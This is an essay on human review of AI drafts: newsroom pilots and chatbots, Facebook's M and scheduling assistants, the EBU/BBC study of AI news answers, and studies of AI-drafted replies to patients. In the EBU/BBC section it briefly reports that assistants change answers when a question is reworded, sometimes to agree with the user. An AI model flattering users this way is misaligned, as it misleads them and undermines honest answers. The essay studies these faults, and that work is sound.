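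Other publishers are trying a similar approach in which a separate editor checks the work. In December 2025 Business Insider began a month-long pilot of AI-generated stories that editors oversee, including politics briefs, obituaries of chief executives and the latest Powerball jackpot. Its editor-in-chief told TheWrap that more reporting wouldn't necessarily "add a ton of value" to such stories. An editor can check a jackpot in seconds, but an obituary may contain dozens of facts about a career that no reporter at the site has looked into.

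Mediahuis, which publishes about 25 titles in five European countries, is testing a longer automated process for routine news. Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* that separate AI agents choose the subject, write the story, find pictures, and check the facts and the legal risks. A person then reviews the story and publishes it. The company's head of AI strategy called the results "very encouraging". But the reviewer did none of the reporting, so she must either research the story herself or rely on the fact-checking agent's warnings.

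### Who checks what, and for how long

Bergens Tidende has three advantages: the reviewer did the reporting, the task is narrow, and with 15 to 20 summaries a day nobody needs to rush. The other newsrooms give some idea of how much each matters. NRK's quiz maker knew his subject but had a broad task, so he caught the errors but lost time. TV2's intern had a broad task and less knowledge, and errors got through. Cleveland.com's reporters usually know their stories, but four stories a day limits their time for the final check.

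With so few cases this is only a rough comparison, but the reviewer's knowledge seems to matter most for whether she notices a fault, and having a narrow task seems to matter most for whether checking is worth the time. Neither helps much if she has to hurry. Managers can do more about time than about knowledge or the task, because they decide how many drafts each person gets.

The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics. One of them, Sannuta Raghu of the Indian news site Scroll, says that staff go over AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", though they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it tires people out. In a poll of more than 2,000 American workers that Social Europe cites, 77 percent also said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand.

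Scroll's limit on how much AI-assisted copy staff must review is a simple remedy. An editor who has two hours a day for checking and needs 12 minutes to check a draft carefully can check ten drafts. If 30 arrive, she has four minutes for each and will either skim them or fall behind. Where every draft needs approval, a limit on reviewing also limits publishing, and a newsroom that bought AI to publish more may not accept one. In the survey of 448 newsrooms described earlier, the most common measure of AI's success was time saved, which 42 percent reported, and a limit like Scroll's looks like a failure by that measure.

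The work also tends to fall on people who are already busy. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, describes asking middle managers to take on AI oversight on top of the daily news. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television says it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" that come with an AI's answer. This is partly why she doubts that the EU's exemption for reviewed texts will work well in practice.

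Raghu is also trying to make each check shorter. Her "News Atom" labels each sentence of a piece of journalism with where the information came from and who said it. If a draft kept those labels, a reviewer could trace a figure to its source without searching for it. But the labels, like linked sources, wouldn't reveal an omission.

### What the reviewer can't see in the draft

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge can check only the material she has. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia, several of whom use AI for research before they write. One journalist asked an AI about a subject she had covered before, and it returned only her own earlier articles. She also couldn't get it to find sources in Arabic on a Middle Eastern foundation.

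To test how sources go missing, the researchers asked three AI systems in October 2026 how long a German plant's groundwater permit lasts and how much water it allows the plant to extract. The investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had reported that the permit runs until 2042 and allows 1.3 million cubic metres a year. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't find these figures, and Gemini 3 wrongly answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres. When the researchers supplied a link to the article, all three answered correctly.

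An editor could catch Gemini's mistake by asking for the source, and the other two systems reported that they had found nothing. An incomplete answer that looks complete is more dangerous. In another test, the researchers asked about a study of deaths in a Chinese heat wave. Its main analysis estimated 1,036 excess deaths, and a supplementary table gave 1,308 under different assumptions. The question was specifically about the supplementary estimate, but all three systems referred only to the main findings or left out the figure. A journalist who asked how many people had died might never learn that a higher estimate existed.

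Listing the five key facts before opening the draft helps with other omissions, but it wouldn't help here if the list came from the same AI research. The journalist needs another source, such as her own search or a call to somebody who knows the subject. This is another reason to have the reporter check the draft, provided she didn't rely on the AI's selection in her reporting.

These tests show how a source can disappear but don't measure how often it happens. The researchers chose only four cases and didn't compare the AI systems with an ordinary search engine, which also puts many sources on later pages, where they are easily missed. Journalists also miss sources when they don't use AI. One broadcaster's editor admitted that they fall into a routine of calling the same experts, and the study found that AI can sometimes widen the choice.

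Yu and colleagues also tested how AI rewrites a finished article for different readers, which is much closer to Bergens Tidende's summaries. Four models adapted 12 articles for five audiences, such as young people, older radio listeners and specialists, using two versions of the instructions. None of the 480 adaptations lost the main idea through an omission. But on average they kept only about three quarters of the two to four pieces of information that a researcher and a journalist had agreed were essential in each article. Telling the models not to change facts, attributions or the balance between positions raised that share by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model.

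If each of an article's three essential points has an independent 75 percent chance of surviving adaptation, 42 percent of adaptations will contain all three. An adaptation can leave out an essential point even if every sentence in it is true. When a German story about converting empty buildings into affordable housing was adapted for young readers, the new version left out that safety rules would still apply.

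This looks much worse than Vold's guess that one summary in ten needs a fix. The tasks differ, and the researchers relied mostly on software to judge which points the summaries kept, though its judgments matched people's in 91 percent of the 103 cases they checked. Different standards may also explain some of the gap. A reporter who asks whether a summary is accurate and covers her main point will approve many that leave out a qualification. She could check each summary against a short list of points it must include, but that would take perhaps another minute and use up most of the time saved in the middle case.

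Even that wouldn't be practical if a newsroom produced a version for every kind of reader. One manager told Yu and colleagues that journalists couldn't read every part of "a thousand versions". The researchers propose automatic checks for the essential points and a way to trace each version to an original that a person has reviewed. Somebody would still have to decide which points are essential, but only once per article.

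Newsrooms may not know which tools their staff used on a draft. An editor at a German public broadcaster uses her own AI assistant at work because the official one doesn't meet all her needs. She has customized it, and her employer can't review the settings because it has never seen them.

Junior staff have the least time to make up for these gaps. "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far," a journalist at a state-affiliated outlet in China told the researchers, adding that every sentence could at least have a source. Requiring sources is a reasonable safeguard against invented statements, but a story about the German plant could have a source for every sentence and still miss CORRECTIV's investigation.

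## Virtual assistants with people behind the answers

Facebook once had people check a virtual assistant's work, much as these newsrooms check their drafts. It launched the assistant, M, in its Messenger chat app in August 2015 for a few hundred people in the San Francisco area. David Marcus, who ran Facebook's messaging products, said people "trained and supervised" the software, according to Business Insider's *Facebook just unveiled its answer to Siri*.

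### One request to M

M was a draft-and-approve system in the strict sense. If a user asked it to send her mother flowers, the software worked out what she wanted and drafted one or more replies, such as a question about her budget. The drafts went first to a "trainer", a contractor with a customer-service background who worked at Facebook's headquarters. The trainer could send a draft unchanged, choose between several, write a new reply or do the job himself, for instance by phoning a florist. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant 'M' isn't actually a robot* reports that Facebook confirmed people monitored every conversation from start to finish.

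The trainer did more for some requests than for others. When someone asked for a joke, the software fetched one from an online service and the trainer approved it if it was funny. To make an appointment for a driving test, the trainer phoned the licensing office. Luckerson (2015), in *Here's how Facebook's new digital assistant works in the real world*, describes a reporter who booked a Thanksgiving flight through M and got advice on changing the departure time to save money, but couldn't get M to call him an Uber.

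Facebook also recorded what the trainers did, including the websites they visited, what they said on the phone and what they typed to users. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* explains that engineers planned to train the software on these records so that it could handle similar requests with less help. Alex Lebrun, who led M's AI team, said a few thousand examples were enough to start building a model, but deep learning, which finds patterns in very large datasets, would need about a million. Marcus said that within six weeks the software went from having no good response to requests for flowers to drafting most of an order, though trainers still approved each message.

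Early users' good impressions are poor evidence that human review works, because the trainers often did the whole task themselves. Quartz noticed that some exchanges that seemed mostly automated went badly, while some of the better ones had delays that suggested a person was involved. Facebook doesn't seem to have published how many faulty drafts the trainers received or how many they caught.

Users couldn't easily tell the difference either. When a reporter asked M who was replying, it answered, "I'm AI, but humans train me." That was true, but he still couldn't tell whether a person had just booked his flight or had only glanced at the software's message.

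### Why M stayed small

Facebook had "a few dozen" trainers for those first few hundred users, a spokesperson told Business Insider for *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant* says M eventually reached about 2,000 people in California, while other reports give figures of up to 10,000. Messenger had 700 million users when M launched.

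The cost would have been steep. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 users each make five requests a week and a trainer spends six minutes on each request. That takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time trainers. At the same rate, 700 million users would need 8.75 million trainers, while Marcus expected to employ thousands. If a trainer costs $20 an hour, each request costs $2 and each user $520 a year. M was free, and Facebook hoped to earn money from the purchases people made through it.

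Automation was supposed to close this gap. In one published estimate, an unnamed person familiar with the project said M never automated more than 30 percent of requests. Nobody outside Facebook can check that figure, and it isn't clear whether a request counted as automated if a trainer had approved the reply. Even if those requests needed no trainer, the invented service would still need about 6 million people. The saving would probably be smaller, because the easy requests are automated first. If trainers used to spend two minutes on each request in the automated 30 percent and six minutes on each of the others, automation would save only 12.5 percent of their time.

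GoButler, another assistant company of the time, did somewhat better, according to its chief executive, who said automation had let it reduce its contractors from 60 to 40. That saving matters to a small company, but a similar cut wouldn't have made M affordable to run for hundreds of millions of people.

M's other difficulty was that it accepted almost any request. People asked it to cut their cable bills, write songs and draw pictures. One Facebook employee had it decorate a colleague's desk in a French style, with a baguette and a beret. Because the service was free, satisfied users had every reason to ask for something harder next time. Lebrun said at the launch that the more the AI could do, the more complex the tasks people would give it. The share of requests handled automatically can therefore fall even if the software is as good as before. If software handles 30 requests in 100 and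 users then add 40 that are too difficult for it, the automated share falls to 21 percent.

Accepting every kind of request also left little training data for each kind. Marcus said that a category such as flowers might need another 10,000 requests, or even a million, before automation worked well. The hypothetical service gets 10,000 requests a week. If one in 100 is for flowers, collecting 10,000 flower requests would take almost two years, most of M's lifetime, and collecting a million would take 192 years.

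Marcus left M so open because Facebook wanted to find out what people would ask an assistant to do, which it couldn't have learned by offering them a menu. Facebook started to narrow the service within months, and M stopped drawing pictures from photographs and sending free coffees, but by then users had seen what a person could do for them.

In April 2017 Facebook released an automated version of M to the public. As CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* describes, this version followed people's conversations and suggested stickers, polls or plans. When two friends discussed a novel with bloodless corpses, M suggested that they make dinner plans. This was silly but harmless, because nothing happened unless one of them accepted the suggestion. In effect, Facebook had made the user the reviewer, which works if she can spot a bad suggestion at a glance but would work much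 less well for an investor who asks whether her dividend is safe.

Facebook closed the original M on 19 January 2018 and moved the contractors to other jobs. In its statement, the company said it had learned a lot about what people expected of an assistant, but didn't mention cost. The explanation that M was too expensive comes from outsiders, though it is hard to doubt given how many people used Messenger. Luckerson wrote two months after the launch that the model wouldn't scale. A later article, quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook's perfect, impossible chatbot*, called the design too expensive to offer to Messenger's users, who by then numbered 1.2 billion.

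### People behind the scheduling e-mails

When M launched, Dennis Mortensen, founder of the scheduling company x.ai, warned that having people work alongside the software, rather than only train it, could slow its progress. He said Facebook might collect data on small tools that a finished assistant wouldn't need. His own company had chosen a much smaller job, arranging meetings. A customer copied "Amy Ingram" or "Andrew Ingram" into an e-mail, and the assistant negotiated a time with the other person.

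Amy refused tasks other than scheduling meetings. In MIT Technology Review's *Is now a good time to meet your new virtual assistant* (2015), the reviewer asked her to remind a colleague to bring his laptop. A reply came a few minutes later saying that the message didn't seem to be about scheduling a meeting. The limit gave x.ai two advantages over M. Nearly every e-mail added to the data on the same task, and a delay of a few minutes is normal for e-mail, so a person could step in without anyone noticing.

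The work was dull. Big Medium quotes interviews by Ellen Huet of Bloomberg with people who had done it at x.ai and at Clara Labs, a competitor. One of them, Calvin, sometimes spent 12 hours a day clicking and highlighting phrases and called the job "either really boring or incredibly frustrating". Another former x.ai trainer was looking forward to a bot taking over.

The trainers highlighted phrases, which suggests that they spent much of their time checking how the software had understood a message, such as whether it took "Thursday" as the proposed day or the day of an earlier meeting. This is quicker than checking a whole reply and gives engineers a precise correction. But people miss rare faults under similar conditions. At 20 seconds a message, a trainer gets through 2,160 messages in 12 hours. If the software misreads 2 percent of them, the trainer has to notice 43 mistakes among more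 than 2,000 correct readings. Big Medium considers playing the bot a good way to test a service on a small audience but a bad long-term job.

Clara Labs used people more selectively. According to *Clara by Clara Labs*, the company's software estimated which of its interpretations were most likely to need checking and sent those to a person, because checking every e-mail thread would have taken too long. UC Today's *Decoding Clara* (2018) reports that by 2018 the company had thousands of remote workers for cases in which the software had no adequate response. Clara could also ask the customer questions, such as whether an appointment was a coffee meeting. Clara Labs was using flagged review, whose usual weakness is that nobody checks a mistake the software rates as safe.

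That weakness matters less in scheduling than in most tasks. The customer sees the invitation in her calendar and can often spot a wrong day. If she doesn't, the mistake will be discovered when only one person turns up for the meeting. The company therefore learns about many of its errors within days, which rarely happens with a wrong answer to a factual question. Researchers at Microsoft also found scheduling suitable for a mixture of software and people. *Calendar.help*, by Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, describes an e-mail assistant that divides common scheduling requests into well-defined workflows.

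It is less clear how much customers knew about the people involved. The NZ Herald described x.ai's product as "an entirely automated personal assistant", but the notes to O'Reilly's *Dennis Mortensen on email bots* show that Mortensen spoke publicly about the 40 trainers who reviewed scheduling data. A customer who had read only the newspaper could reasonably have assumed that no stranger saw her e-mails. The person she was trying to meet was even less likely to know about the trainers, because he had not signed up for the service.

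Clara was more open about using people, at least later on. Recruiting Headlines' *Clara now offers interview scheduling support backed by machine learning* describes the service as a "human-in-the-loop approach" combining software with the judgement of an expert team. Recruiters were paying for that judgement, so the company had good reason to advertise it.

Clara Labs' *The AI Scheduling Assistant who Runs on Your Schedule and Your Rules* now promises lawyers, accountants and financial advisers that no reviewer or contractor reads their e-mails, and claims that human review "was never part of the design". That claim can't be true of the service recruiters used in 2018. Salesforce Ventures' *Clara Labs* lists the company as acquired, so the current Clara may be a new product under an old name.

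The new promise does reflect a real risk of review that newsrooms hardly face. A news story will be public anyway, but a lawyer's e-mail about a meeting may reveal who her client is. Each additional reviewer makes a mistake less likely but a leak more likely. Most of a scheduling assistant's mistakes are minor and easy to notice, so a lawyer may well prefer them to the added risk of a leak.

### What replaced the person behind each answer

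News organisations that offer chatbots to the public face the same problem of scale as M, but with less money. During the 2024 American presidential election, VG's text chatbot answered about 100,000 questions. TV2's chatbot, a video avatar of its news anchor Kjetil H. Dale, answered about 70,000, according to Reisjå and Løvlie. Spending one minute checking each answer would have taken journalists more than 2,800 hours, and many of the questions presumably arrived at the same time, when the election was in the news.

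Both newsrooms' guidelines required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, and required any exceptions to be clearly marked. A chatbot that replies immediately has to be an exception, because nobody can approve its answers first. NRK did not face this problem because its internal policy ruled out public services that used generative AI.

The numbers show that people used the chatbots, but they don't measure accuracy. Norwegian readers were also poorly equipped to notice mistakes about American politics. VG, TV2 and Dagbladet planned similar chatbots for Norway's own election in 2025, hoping to replace the usual party quizzes, and these had to meet a higher standard. Dagbladet considered avatars of the party leaders. But the newsrooms couldn't get the systems to answer accurately enough. VG's AI manager blamed the larger number of parties (22 ran, and nine won seats)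 and readers' more detailed questions about their own country.

Newsrooms shelved the plans partly over accuracy and partly because user tests found little interest in election chatbots. NRK learned that people preferred choosing from a list to describing their politics in their own words. Newsrooms might have accepted more errors if they had seen more demand. Dagbladet's AI manager said after the election that the paper had been a little afraid of creating services that "trifle with democracy".

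Testing a chatbot before launch resembles an editor's approval of a template, since people examine the system and not each answer. Testing is a weaker check, because an editor can read every sentence a template can produce, while readers can ask a chatbot anything. But a small test can expose a bad system. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, testers who ask 50 questions will find at least one error 99.5 percent of the time. Showing that a system is good enough for an election takes far more questions.

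As a compromise, TV2 gave its reporters Valgvenn, an assistant trained on the parties' programmes, and gave voters a finished quiz. This meant a person checked the software's answers before the public saw them. That person still missed some errors, but had to check one set of answers that everyone would see instead of a new answer for each voter.

VG tried a different arrangement with HeiVG, a general chatbot launched in spring 2025. It called HeiVG a "non-editorial service", signalling that the paper couldn't fully vouch for the answers. The label may affect VG's legal liability, but it gives readers little practical help. They go to a newspaper's chatbot because they trust the newspaper, and a warning about the whole service doesn't show them which answers are wrong. VG removed HeiVG in March 2026 because too few people used it. The label may have contributed to the low use, but so may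 the many other chatbots available.

### Chat Migrante's sources and tests

Factchequeado's chatbot, Chat Migrante, can use only official sources and journalism that its staff have selected. Botalite, the technology arm of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, built it. According to the Reuters Institute, Factchequeado chose a company in Spain partly because European data protection standards would then apply. Users' questions may reveal their immigration status, so data protection matters, as does care over who reads the conversations during a review.

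Restricting the chatbot's sources lets the editor do part of her work in advance. She checks a government page once, and the chatbot can use it in thousands of answers. This should reduce answers based on rumours or bad websites. The software can still misstate what a good page says, combine two rules that apply to different people or leave out an exception. If the answer isn't in the collection, the safest response is to say so, and staff have to test whether the chatbot does.

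Factchequeado's regular automated tests and fortnightly staff evaluations cover different risks. An automated test can run the same 200 questions after every software update and compare the replies with approved answers, but it will keep using an outdated approved answer until somebody changes it. A person who evaluates real conversations can notice outdated answers, as well as questions nobody thought to put in the test.

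But many people can get a wrong answer in the two weeks between evaluations. Suppose a government office changes a deadline the day after an evaluation, and 100 people a day ask about it. If nobody updates the source before the next evaluation, about 1,300 people get the old deadline. Somebody therefore needs to check for rule changes every day, which takes much less time than reading every answer.

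Small evaluations are also bad at showing whether a chatbot is slowly getting worse. If an update raises the share of wrong answers from 5 percent to 10, evaluators need about 430 answers from before the update and 430 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. To detect a rise from 5 percent to 7, they need about 2,200 from each period. Reading both sets at three minutes an answer would take 220 hours, so a small organisation will mostly find large failures. It can improve its chances of finding the most harmful errors by concentrating on questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage, such as those about deadlines and deportation.

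### How often unreviewed answers go wrong

Most people who ask an AI about the news use a general assistant, whose answers no editor has read. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of these answers, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages.

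About 45 percent of the responses had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the biggest cause, with significant problems in 31 percent of responses, according to the report by the EBU and BBC. Major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 percent (EBU, 2025). Including minor faults, 81 percent of responses had some problem, according to ASIS International.

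Gemini accounts for a good part of the headline figure of 45 percent. It had significant issues in 76 percent of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the broadcasters tested each assistant equally often, the other three still averaged about 35 percent, so the headline figure overstates the rate for a typical assistant.

The assistants had been improving. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37 percent. The assistants' makers have since replaced the models, so these mid-2025 results may not match today's error rates. The tests by Yu and colleagues described earlier show that newer models can still miss or invent figures, but they don't measure how often this happens.

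The broadcasters also have a stake in the subject, because assistants compete with them for audiences and use their journalism. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and journalists are well qualified to judge news answers. But their stake may have made them stricter about sourcing than an ordinary user would be, because a missing attribution harms a broadcaster more than it harms someone who only wants to know who won an election.

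A false attribution harms both the user and the publisher. If an assistant credits the BBC with a claim it never made, the user has a reason to believe the claim, and the BBC can't edit the answer. Ole Reissmann, director of AI at Der Spiegel, told the Reuters Institute that AI systems outside the magazine's control take its journalism apart, reassemble it and attach the magazine's name. Der Spiegel now works with companies including Google on how their products present and credit its stories. This could improve many answers at once, but the magazine still can't check an answer before a user reads it.

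The 45 percent roughly corresponds to e, the share of drafts with a fault. The study did not measure the catch rate, so the figure doesn't show how many errors human review would have prevented. If reviewers caught a third of the faulty answers, as the doctors did with their drafted replies to patients, 30 percent of all answers would still have a significant issue. With a catch rate of 80 percent, 9 percent would.

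The journalists who evaluated the answers found all these faults, which shows that people can find them. But the journalists were looking for faults, and no user was waiting for them to finish. A reviewer with 30 seconds might notice a missing source and overlook an outdated fact. The journalists may have missed faults too, and the study's figures would not include those.

The study also did not compare the answers with what journalists would have written. If 5 percent of journalists' answers to the same questions had significant issues, reviewers would have to catch 89 percent of the faulty AI answers to match that rate (1 − 5/45). If the journalists' rate was 15 percent under the same strict rules, reviewers would have to catch 67 percent.

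Reading answers one at a time would also miss some of the faults listed in the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study. One is that assistants respond differently when a user rewords a question, sometimes to agree with the user. A reviewer who sees only one version of the answer can't notice the difference. Testers can easily find this fault by asking the question several ways before any user does.

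Researchers could test what review would fix by having journalists correct a few hundred assistant answers under a realistic time limit. A separate panel would grade the original answers, the corrected versions, and answers that other journalists had written from scratch, without knowing which were which. The researchers would also have to record how long the user would have waited.

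## Drafted replies in clinics and customer service

Hospitals and customer-service desks can compare AI drafts with the replies their staff send, because their software stores both, along with the time of each step. Outsiders could apparently never compare M's drafts with its trainers' messages in this way. Most of the published evidence comes from hospitals that use records software from the American company Epic Systems. Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients in April 2023, and many US health systems have since adopted them, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

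### From a patient's message to a reply

Suppose a patient writes through her hospital's website that her elbow hurts and asks whether she needs an X-ray. In the version Stanford tested, one language model classifies the message as a general question or as being about test results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, receives the prompt for that category, the patient's message, details such as her age and allergies, and the notes from her last visit, and writes a draft. On a day when Epic measured this, producing a draft took 55 seconds on average. M's users had to wait while a trainer worked, but patients don't expect a doctor to answer within a minute.

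The clinician sees the message and the draft together and clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply". If she starts with the draft, she can edit it freely before sending it. Starting with a blank reply amounts to rejecting the draft, but the log doesn't record why she did so. The draft may have contained a dangerous mistake, or she may have found it quicker to type a short reply herself.

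Researchers use the log to split her time into reading and writing. Reading time runs from when she last opened the message to when she starts a reply, and writing time runs from then until she sends it.

### The first pilots

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared Stanford's five-week pilot in July and August 2023 with the five weeks before it. The 162 participants were doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. On average, a clinician used the draft for 20 percent of the replies that had one. The figure for all clinicians' replies combined was only about 14 percent, because those who answered the most messages tended to use drafts less. Pharmacists in primary care used 44 percent of their drafts and nurses there used 11 percent, though there were only eight pharmacists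 and four nurses.

The drafts saved no measurable time. The average reply took 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the pilot could hardly have detected a saving, because clinicians used a draft for only about one reply in nine, partly because a quarter of replies had no draft. Even if every draft they used had saved a minute, the average reply would have been only six or seven seconds quicker, which is well within the margin of error of about 17 seconds either way.

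Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, a large drop given that they mostly ignored the tool. A draft may make it easier to start a reply even if the clinician rewrites it. But the pilot had no control group, so a quieter month or the tool's novelty could also explain the change.

A study at the University of California San Diego had a better design. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) gave drafts immediately to 25 of 52 volunteer physicians, chosen at random, and to the other 27 three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who hadn't volunteered served as a comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 22 percent and reply length by 18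 percent. Writing time fell by 6 percent, which could be chance. The volunteers had typically spent about 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing, so the drafts added roughly six seconds of reading and saved perhaps four of writing.

The team also published some drafts beside the replies physicians sent. One patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be needed. The physician kept only the opening sentence, about being glad the knee was better, and then explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first.

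Another draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose because the pharmacy had it in stock. It also mentioned a "new phenomena vaccine", presumably meaning pneumonia. The physician kept the friendly remarks, including the wish for a safe trip to Thailand, but asked the patient whether the dose was too high and deleted "phenomena". Both final replies kept mostly the drafts' polite remarks. Some physicians valued the politeness, while others found the drafts "overly nice" or too quick to recommend an appointment.

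### Drafts for messages that nobody answers

Later studies have found similar levels of use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts, and better prompts raised the share from 12 to 20 percent over the period. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

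The system also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that received no reply. Many of these messages presumably just said thank you. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a reply took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, a saving of 24 seconds. If 100 messages arrive, about 20 get a reply and about four of those replies start from a draft, assuming that the 19.4 percent refers to messages that got a reply. Those four drafts save about 96 seconds in total, which staff would lose if they spent one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts.

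Even the 24 seconds may not be a real saving, because staff decided when to use a draft and may have used drafts for the easier messages. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages likely to benefit. This would reduce the clutter, but the software would have to predict which messages those are.

### More than half used, but mostly rewritten

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen between March and June 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58 percent), but in 302 of those the final text matched the draft by less than 10 percent on a standard measure of shared words. The clinicians may have clicked "start with draft" by mistake or changed their minds. The other 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a meaningful part of the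 draft, which is close to the American figures.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading, seconds | Writing, seconds | Total, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started with the draft, kept under 10 percent | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started with the draft, kept 10 percent or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from scratch, but 19 seconds more reading. Their total time was not reliably different. The times are medians, so reading and writing don't add up to the total.

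They did send longer replies, though, with a median of 54 words compared with 34. Even though the clinic saved no time, it gained something if the extra words helped patients, but much less if they were mostly pleasantries. The study didn't collect patients' opinions, so it doesn't show which was the case.

Use of the drafts also varied between departments, from 21 percent in oncology to 100 percent in orthopaedics. All departments used the same prompts, which may have suited some kinds of questions better than others.

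Other hospitals' results are mostly similar. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, almost every draft needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. One exception is a poster from the University of California, Irvine, *InBasket Utilization for Primary and Subspecialty Providers with Generative AI Implementation*, which reports preliminary data showing that both primary and specialty care providers spent less time on replies.

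Better drafts would reduce rewriting but not necessarily checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8 percent of the content, yet didn't report a significant time saving. According to the paper, this was because they were still responsible for the reports and had to verify everything. Three physicians are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the Dutch finding that reading uses up the time saved on writing.

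### What is wrong with the drafts

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used Stanford's records to build a list of errors in drafts, because counting edits doesn't show which faults the drafts contain. Physicians and researchers wrote a first version. A language model then applied it to 1,000 sets of patient message, draft and final reply, and proposed new entries when nothing on the list fitted. A physician reorganised the result into 59 kinds of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, privacy and security, bias and stigma, and accessibility. The errors range from greeting the patient by the wrong name to failing to say what to do if symptoms get worse.

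The team also built an automatic checker that uses this list. It searches the hospital's archive for up to five similar messages that clinicians have already answered, preferring those from the same doctor and department. A language model receives these exchanges with the new message and draft, checks whether the draft contains an error and, if so, classifies it using the list. The old replies help because they show hospital practices that medical textbooks don't cover, such as which staff member handles a particular request.

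The researchers compared the checker with a physician who labelled 100 drafts. The checker's error labels exactly matched the physician's for 33 drafts when it didn't have the old replies, and for 50 when it did. It found 58 percent of the errors the physician had found, while 56 percent of the errors it reported weren't on the physician's list. A clinician who received these warnings would see more false alarms than correct warnings, at least by that physician's standards. The checker was particularly bad at detecting drafts that broke the hospital's own procedures, some of which were unwritten.

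The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts. The researchers had deliberately included many drafts that the checker had flagged, so this is not the error rate for all of Stanford's drafts. The checker flagged about 20 percent of the full set of 1,570 drafts.

Clinicians had used only 132 of those 1,570 drafts. The checker counted an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. Clinicians therefore seem to avoid many of the bad drafts, which protects patients even if the log doesn't record it as a correction. They were especially likely to discard drafts that left the patient's question partly unanswered or contained another patient's details.

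Some subtler errors, such as failing to send the patient for more urgent care or to mention another possible diagnosis, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. This would fit with reviewers finding errors of omission hardest to notice, but the largest increase was only 1.1 percentage points, and one extra faulty draft among 132 raises the rate by 0.8 points. The checker also counted errors in the drafts before editing, so clinicians may have fixed some of them before replying.

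### The Dartmouth study

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing burden without observing any editing. They had 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system from 2020 to 2024. They generated drafts afterwards, not on live messages, and calculated how much a clinician would have had to change to arrive at her own reply. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, obscures this by describing a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, though it does say that measuring the actual time spent on editing is future work.

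The method compares each draft with a clinician's reply sentence by sentence. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that she could keep, and recall (R) is the share of her own reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them in a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The best commercial model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43 when its prompt explained what good replies contain. A clinician would have had to delete four fifths of its draft and write more than half of the final reply herself. Its F1 score was 0.26, which the paper interprets as 26 percent less editing.

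That interpretation assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one. If deletion took no effort, the recall figure would matter more, and the clinician would have 43 percent less to write. But she has to read a sentence before deciding to delete it, and the score doesn't include reading. The 26 percent comes from 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, with replies by paid clinicians, the smaller models averaged at most 0.14, even after the researchers adapted them to the task.

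When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was only 0.24, so the best model's drafts were about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's would have been. Much of the editing in this study therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the software, and a better general-purpose model wouldn't remove that editing. The researchers conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians.

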